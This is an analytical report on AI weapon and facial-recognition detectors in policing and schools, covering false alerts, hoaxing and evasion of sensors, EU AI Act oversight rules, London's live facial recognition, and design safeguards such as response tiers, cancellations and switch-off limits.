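A second kind of sensor helps most against provocation if both sensors must agree. The table uses invented figures for a camera and an independent second sensor, each of which catches 90 percent of ordinary gunmen. An evader can cut the camera's rate to 30 percent. A hoaxer can fool the camera 80 percent of the time and the second sensor 5 percent of the time.

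| Rule for an alert | Ordinary gunman detected | Evader detected | Hoaxer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Both sensors agree | 81% | 27% | 4% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 93% | 81% |

The operator has to choose which kind of manipulation to guard against, unless a signal from one sensor triggers only a check and matching signals from both send police. Attackers can also undermine the independence between sensors assumed in the table. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe designs that fool visible-light and thermal cameras together, and they call the defences "fragmented" because a remedy for one sensor or material often fails for another.

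Reviewers with local knowledge are a better defence against a provoked alert than reviewers who see only the picture, because the hoaxer chose what the picture shows. Local knowledge does little against evasion, because the system never sends reviewers an alert about a gun it failed to detect.

Rate limits can help with floods, but a crude limit can hide a real threat. If the system silences a camera after ten alerts, a hoaxer needs to trigger only ten false ones before a real gun can pass unreported. Without any limit, a flood can delay review for hours. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per alert can handle 120 an hour, so if 600 arrive in one hour, the last waits four more hours. It is safer to group repeated alerts from one camera into a single item, show the newest picture and keep processing alerts from other cameras. When alerts suddenly surge, the system should also warn that someone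 may be tampering with it.

Courts have punished some swatters severely. Barriss received 20 years in prison, and Alan Filion, the teenager behind Torswats, received four years in 2025 after making more than 375 hoax calls. Prison sentences can stop a prolific caller, but they deter others only if they expect to be caught. False caller IDs and foreign phone services give them less reason to expect that. The alliance's respondents were still handling many hoaxes after Filion's arrest.

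Penalties for false alerts are riskier when the alerts are automated, because the person in the picture may not have meant to cause one, like the boy with the clarinet in Oviedo. A rule that punished everyone who set off a detector would penalize students for the software's mistakes. Investigators would need evidence of intent, such as messages planning a false alert or traces of a break-in to the system.

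## Rules for acting on alerts

Courts imprison hoaxers after officers have already gone to the wrong door. Other rules are meant to work earlier, when someone reviews an alert, passes it on or buys the system. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, sets the most detailed duties for reviewers, but those duties probably won't cover most of the gun, gunshot and crowd detectors described so far.

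### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to ensure that people can oversee those systems effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

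In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues followed up their flight-simulator study by teaching some participants about automation bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong recommendations from the automated aid, but were no better at noticing events it had missed.

A developer could probably meet much of the duty in Article 14 with a manual and a cancel button. ZeroEyes' reviewers could already reject the picture of the boy with the clarinet, but they did not know it was dress-up day, and Article 14 does not clearly require anyone to give reviewers that kind of local information.

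### Two people before anyone acts

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic logs are enough to record both checks.

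The rule does not apply to police, migration or border work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national parliament could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes are the most likely to end in an arrest. The rule also does not cover gun or crowd alerts because they do not identify anyone.

Even where a rule requires a second person to check an alert, that check may add less than expected. In a 2000 experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss events it failed to announce. At Kenwood, however, the school district's reviewers rejected a picture that the vendor's staff had approved, so a second check can work when the second reviewers work for a different employer.

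In the invented city described earlier, the weaker reviewer let 50 false alerts through to police. Requiring approval from a second, fully independent reviewer of the same quality would cut this to 2.5. If the blur that fooled the first reviewer fooled the second in half of those cases, 25 would remain. If each reviewer passes 90 percent of the real guns and their mistakes are independent, the pair passes 81 percent.

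### Which detectors the Act leaves out

The Act's annex of high-risk uses includes several kinds of police work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of police systems that would generally not count as high-risk, including weapon detectors, gunshot sensors, and software that detects unusual movements such as running, a fighting stance or a posture that suggests a weapon. The software in Mannheim and Hamburg closely matches this last type. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* also places software that predicts overcrowding or stampedes outside the category for predicting who will become a victim of crime.

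The draft guidelines leave out gunshot sensors because they detect sounds rather than people. Although the microphone detects only sounds, the officers who respond to its alerts stop people. Under the same guidelines, the police categories mainly cover systems that are applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions, and a gun alert influences what officers decide to do.

Some alert systems could still be high-risk under a separate heading for emergency services, which covers software intended to decide when or where to send responders. The Commission's example is a wildfire system that triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send them, even though staff keep the final decision. Software that sends gun alerts straight to patrol cars might qualify by analogy, but the same software might not if a reviewer decides whether to call police. A vendor could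 then avoid the Act's rules on human oversight by adding a reviewer, even one who does the job badly.

The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, but there is no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Even the final version will not bind the EU's Court of Justice. National law can also go further. For example, France required human control of event detectors at the Olympics and a prefect's approval for each use.

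### The ban on predicting offenders

Among other systems, Article 5 bans software that predicts solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It has been in place since February 2025.

The ban would clearly cover Xinjiang's platform, which flagged people for using too much electricity, if a European police force ran it. Chicago's list is a harder case because it used arrests and gunshot injuries as well as personal characteristics. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, the exception requires reasonable suspicion about the person. The list scored people whom police did not suspect of any current crime, so the ban would probably cover it, though a police force could argue that arrest records are verifiable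 facts.

The ban does not cover forecasts about places, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices*. PredPol's boxes would therefore be legal, and the draft guidelines also leave such maps out of the high-risk police categories. The ban does not prevent the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues modelled, because the loop needs only records about places. Civil-society groups quoted in Statewatch's *EU human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines* complain of "various grave loopholes" in the Act's treatment of policing and migration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

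### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems in the annex, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028.

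According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A police force that buys facial recognition in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before EU law requires a second person to check a match.

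### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and rarely improve on the algorithm when it fails. He also argues that human oversight lets officials justify buying a tool they could not defend by itself, and then blame the overseer when the tool fails.

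The gun-detection cases fit the second argument quite well. Omnilert and the school district both defended the Kenwood system by saying that it sends possible gun detections to people, who make the decision. Public attention then moved to the principal, who had made a mistake but had not chosen the software, the text messages or the list of recipients.

The first argument applies less well here. Reviewers rejected the great majority of alerts in Baltimore County and at the Paris transport operator RATP, so they do catch many errors. Green's evidence comes largely from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where reviewers can't find the right answer by looking at a picture. Telling a bag of chips from a gun should be easier, although the vendor's reviewer at Kenwood failed to do so.

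In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people are in the loop for many reasons besides correcting errors. Someone may be there to explain a decision, slow it down, treat the affected person with dignity or take responsibility. A law that only demands "a human" leaves the job undefined, so they want lawmakers to state the job and design the system around it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, practitioners similarly warn that oversight depends on training and authority.

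Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then decide whether to accept the plan. A school district could meet the evidence requirement fairly cheaply by testing its reviewers with pictures whose contents are already known and publishing the results. Omnilert and ZeroEyes could run and publish these tests for all their customers at once.

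### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition to search for people on a watchlist. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with the list. The police immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the system scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, and the police reported 962 arrests after deployments (Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)).

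These numbers are much better than those of any gun or behaviour detector discussed so far. The false-positive rate was about 1 in 300,000 faces. The South East Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. If the 0.56 percent figure refers to the same ten false alerts, there were around 1,800 alerts in total.

Most of the high precision comes from the base rate. About one face in 1,700 was a true match, because police choose places where they expect wanted people and put many names on the list. The hypothetical gun detector's false-positive rate was only three times as high, yet just one in 1,100 of its alerts was true. If London's software were used to detect something as rare as that gun, about one alert in 370 would be true.

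A true match also does not by itself justify an arrest. Some people are on the list because a court has set conditions on them, and Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest.

The Met also bases its threshold on an outside test. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software with volunteers walking past the cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 percent of the volunteers on the list and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 other passers-by when the list had 10,000 names. At lower thresholds, it made significantly more errors with Black people. The Met runs it at 0.64, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. Nobody knows how many, because the system does not record the people it misses. None of the gun detection buyers in the cases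 above had a comparable independent test to rely on.

The ethnic breakdown of the errors deserves more attention than the Met gave it. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The Met called the sample very small and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. But if half of the passers-by were Black and everyone was equally likely to be misidentified, eight or more of the ten errors would involve Black people only about 5 percent of the time. If 30 percent were Black, it would happen less than 0.2 percent of the time. So either about half of the people scanned were Black, or the Met ran a different test. The watchlist could be part of the explanation, because software can mistake a passer-by only for someone who is on it. The Met could largely settle the question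 by publishing the ethnic make-up of the list and of the crowds.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

After an alert, an officer decides whether to approach the person. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, but spoke to them only briefly. They arrested no one, so the mistakes did little damage. An officer who expects to check someone's identity has much less reason to draw a weapon than one who expects a gunman.

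In an earlier deployment near London Bridge, on 23 February 2024, the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. *The South East Londoner* reports that they held him for 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents.

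A second reviewer would probably not have helped, because brothers look alike. The documents were the independent evidence, but the officers were slow to accept them. A rule could, for example, require officers to end the stop when the person shows a valid identity document in another name, unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. Some wanted people whom the system matched correctly would then get away by using borrowed or well-forged documents.

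Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose places and targets, not that facial recognition was unlawful in principle. The court disagreed, citing the limited set of permitted uses, the watchlist criteria, approval by senior officers and a mandatory assessment of each deployment's effect on people's rights.

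The ruling concerned a policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after Thompson's stop, so the judges did not decide whether the stop was handled well. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality, and the court refused to admit expert reports on how effective the technology was. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions open. The same day, Starkey (2026) reported plans to appeal in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

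EU law has a stricter approval process. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, police generally need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use of live facial recognition. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the application fails they must stop and delete the data. The approval process guards against badly chosen deployments, but it would not have prevented Thompson's stop if the deployment was justified.

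### Cancelling an alert and describing it

The Kenwood alert needed a cancellation that replaced the original message. The closest real test of such a mechanism came on 13 January 2018, when Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system, partly because it had no cancellation message ready. Afterwards it prepared one that staff could send at once, and required two people to send an alert.

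A school system could do the same by having each alert open a live page that shows its current status, instead of sending a picture that stays in a text message. If the safety office cancelled the alert, the page would show the cancellation above the picture, and the dispatch centre would receive it too. Neither Hawaii nor Baltimore County has published a test of whether people notice such corrections in time. One person's mistaken cancellation would reach everybody and leave nobody to act on the original alert, so anyone at the scene who has seen a gun must still be able to call police directly.

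The second change would have dispatchers tell officers whether software or a person reported the gun, and whether anyone has checked the report. For example, a dispatcher could say "camera software flagged a possible gun at 7:04, no witness, reviewers rejected it" in a few seconds. Paul Taylor's simulator study is the closest evidence, but it did not include a message like this.

It would be easy to add the message "software flagged a possible gun" to the experiment. Suppose it lowered the share of officers who shoot a man with a phone from 62 percent to 45 percent. With about 130 officers for each message, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Other officers should face a man who really has a gun, because the main risk of the cautious wording is that it might make officers react too slowly, and nobody has measured this.

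### Matching the response to the evidence

Response tiers match what officers do to the strength of the evidence. After an alert that no one has reviewed, staff would only call the site or look at another camera. If a reviewer thinks a reported gun is real, officers would head to the site but keep their distance while someone checks. If a witness or a second sensor confirms the gun, they would go in immediately.

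Burglar alarms provide the best evidence for this. Nearly all the burglar alarms that police in Salt Lake City answered were false. From December 2000, officers responded only after a private guard or someone else at the property had confirmed the problem, and police trips to alarms fell by about 90 percent. But officers still answered hold-up alarms at once, and a gun alert is more like a hold-up alarm than a burglar alarm. The tiers could also fail if reviewers expect more blame for a missed gun than for a false alarm and so put every alert in the top tier.

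Drones let police see a scene before officers arrive. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, and say that in close to a quarter of flights they did not need to send a patrol. In one case the department describes, a caller reported a man waving a gun, and the drone pilot saw him use the object to light a cigarette. New York police began sending drones to some ShotSpotter alerts in 2024.

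These results do not show that drones reduce the use of force. The Chula Vista figures come from the police, who did not randomly choose which calls got a drone. A fair test would alternate between days with and without drones and count drawn guns, handcuffings and injuries. The flights also film people who have nothing to do with the call. *Wired* analysed about 10,000 Chula Vista flights in 2024 and found that residents of poorer neighbourhoods were more exposed to them and that about one flight in ten had no stated purpose.

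A drone is also of little use inside a school, where the boy with the clarinet was. At Kenwood, it would have arrived after sunset. A thermal camera would have shown four teenagers standing around, which might have calmed the officers, but it probably wouldn't have shown what one of them was holding. A real gunman gains time only if officers wait for the drone to arrive.

A second sensor or a 911 call provides more independent evidence, as the higher confirmation rates in Durham and Fayetteville suggest. Police could use this second signal to decide how officers approach. Requiring it before sending anyone would miss some real threats. Durham similarly lets officers go to the scene quickly but bars them from detaining anyone solely because of an alert. The pilot drew no complaints, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because the city had no comparison group and only a few alerts a day.

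### Public records, switch-off limits and expiry dates

Oversight of a whole system depends on records that connect each alert to what police did. Chicago's inspector general could not match many of the stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter to any alert. If stop reports had a required field for the alert's number, auditors would not have to search for keywords. Useful records would also include alerts that led to nothing, the reviewer's decision and any force used. Keeping these records takes some clerical time but does not weaken the response to a real threat. Publishing them does not reduce harm by itself, but it gives councils and courts the means to do so.

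A switch-off limit suspends the system automatically when it performs badly enough. Precision is a bad measure for this in schools, because in a school where no one brings a gun, every alert is false and precision is zero however good the software is. The number of police responses that found no weapon is a better measure, but a single school has too few of them to tell a good system from a bad one, so the limit has to cover a whole district. Suppose a district suspends its detector after the seventh such response in a year. A system that causes three a year on average would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching the limit in a given year, while one that causes twelve would have about a 95 percent chance.

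Few police forces or schools have tried firm limits on false alerts. Hempfield Area High School turned off its detector without having agreed on a limit, and Berlin's police president has named only an extreme one. Limits also give staff a reason to relabel false alerts, as Hamburg's "technically relevant" category allows, so someone outside the agency should count them. If a system detects real threats, suspending it removes that protection. By the Crime Lab's uncertain estimate, suspending Chicago's gunshot sensors could have led to as many as 85 more deaths a year.

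Expiry dates have a longer record. The French trial had an end date and a compulsory evaluation, which produced some of the most detailed public counts of alerts. Parliament then extended the trial twice, although the evaluators had found only limited benefits. In Chicago, the ShotSpotter contract ran out and the mayor did not renew it. An expiry date makes politicians decide whether to continue a system. If the law also requires an evaluation, they have good evidence for that decision, but they may not follow it. A useful system could also end simply because a council votes late.

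### Rules for sellers and buyers

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 settlement with Evolv requires the company to have evidence for any claims it makes about detection, false alarms or cost savings. The settlement also lets certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023, according to GRC Report's *FTC Cracks Down on Evolv Technologies Over Misleading AI Security Claims*. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel multi-year contracts.

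Evolv told the BBC that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, and that it did not have to pay anything. That is a generous description, since the case was about whether the scanners did what the company had said they would. The order only covers what Evolv tells its customers, so a school could receive an accurate false-alarm rate, buy the scanner anyway and still have no plan for responding to an alert. The order would make people less safe from real weapons only if a school canceled its contract and put nothing in the scanner's place.

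State lawmakers have dealt with gun detection mainly by funding it. In 2024 the Kansas legislature set aside up to $5 million for software in schools, on conditions so specific that only ZeroEyes met them. The product had to be in use in at least 30 states and recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm. The conditions set no limit on false alerts and did not mention cancellations. Governor Laura Kelly used a line-item veto against the restrictive language. Iowa created a grant fund for such software the same year. A grant law is a convenient place for rules on alerts, because a state can refuse to pay until a district shows who receives alerts, who may call police and how a cancellation reaches them.

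### How the designs compare

The last column assumes that the alert is true and someone really does have a weapon.

| Design | Best evidence | Cost when the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Training reviewers about automation bias | Simulator experiment: fewer wrong actions, no fewer misses | Small, unless reviewers become too sceptical |
| Two separate reviewers | Mixed: crews did no better in a simulator, but a second team was right at Kenwood | Some seconds, and more real alerts rejected |
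| Independently tested threshold | Laboratory test and field counts for London's facial recognition | A higher threshold misses more |
| Cancellation that replaces the alert | By analogy with Hawaii's missile warning | A wrong cancellation stops everyone |
| Naming software as the source | By analogy with Taylor's simulator study | Officers may react too slowly |
| Response tiers | By analogy with burglar alarms in Salt Lake City | Delay if officers wait for a check |
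| Drone or second camera first | Police figures, no controlled trial | None if officers set off at once |
| Second sensor | Higher confirmation rates in North Carolina | A missed threat if both signals are required |
| No detention on an alert alone | One-year pilot in Durham without a comparison group | A shooter may walk away |
| Alert and stop records | Audits that exposed errors | None beyond staff time |
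| Switch-off limit | Untested | Loss of whatever the system would have detected |
| Expiry date with evaluation | France and Chicago, with opposite outcomes | Loss of a useful system if it lapses |

When an agency combines several checks that can each stop an alert, police miss more real guns. If the software catches 90 percent of visible guns and three successive checks each pass 90 percent of the real alerts, police hear about only 66 percent of the guns. Checks that run while officers are on their way avoid this loss. They change what the officers know on arrival, and whether the officers approach a teenager with guns drawn or first ask him from a distance what he is holding.
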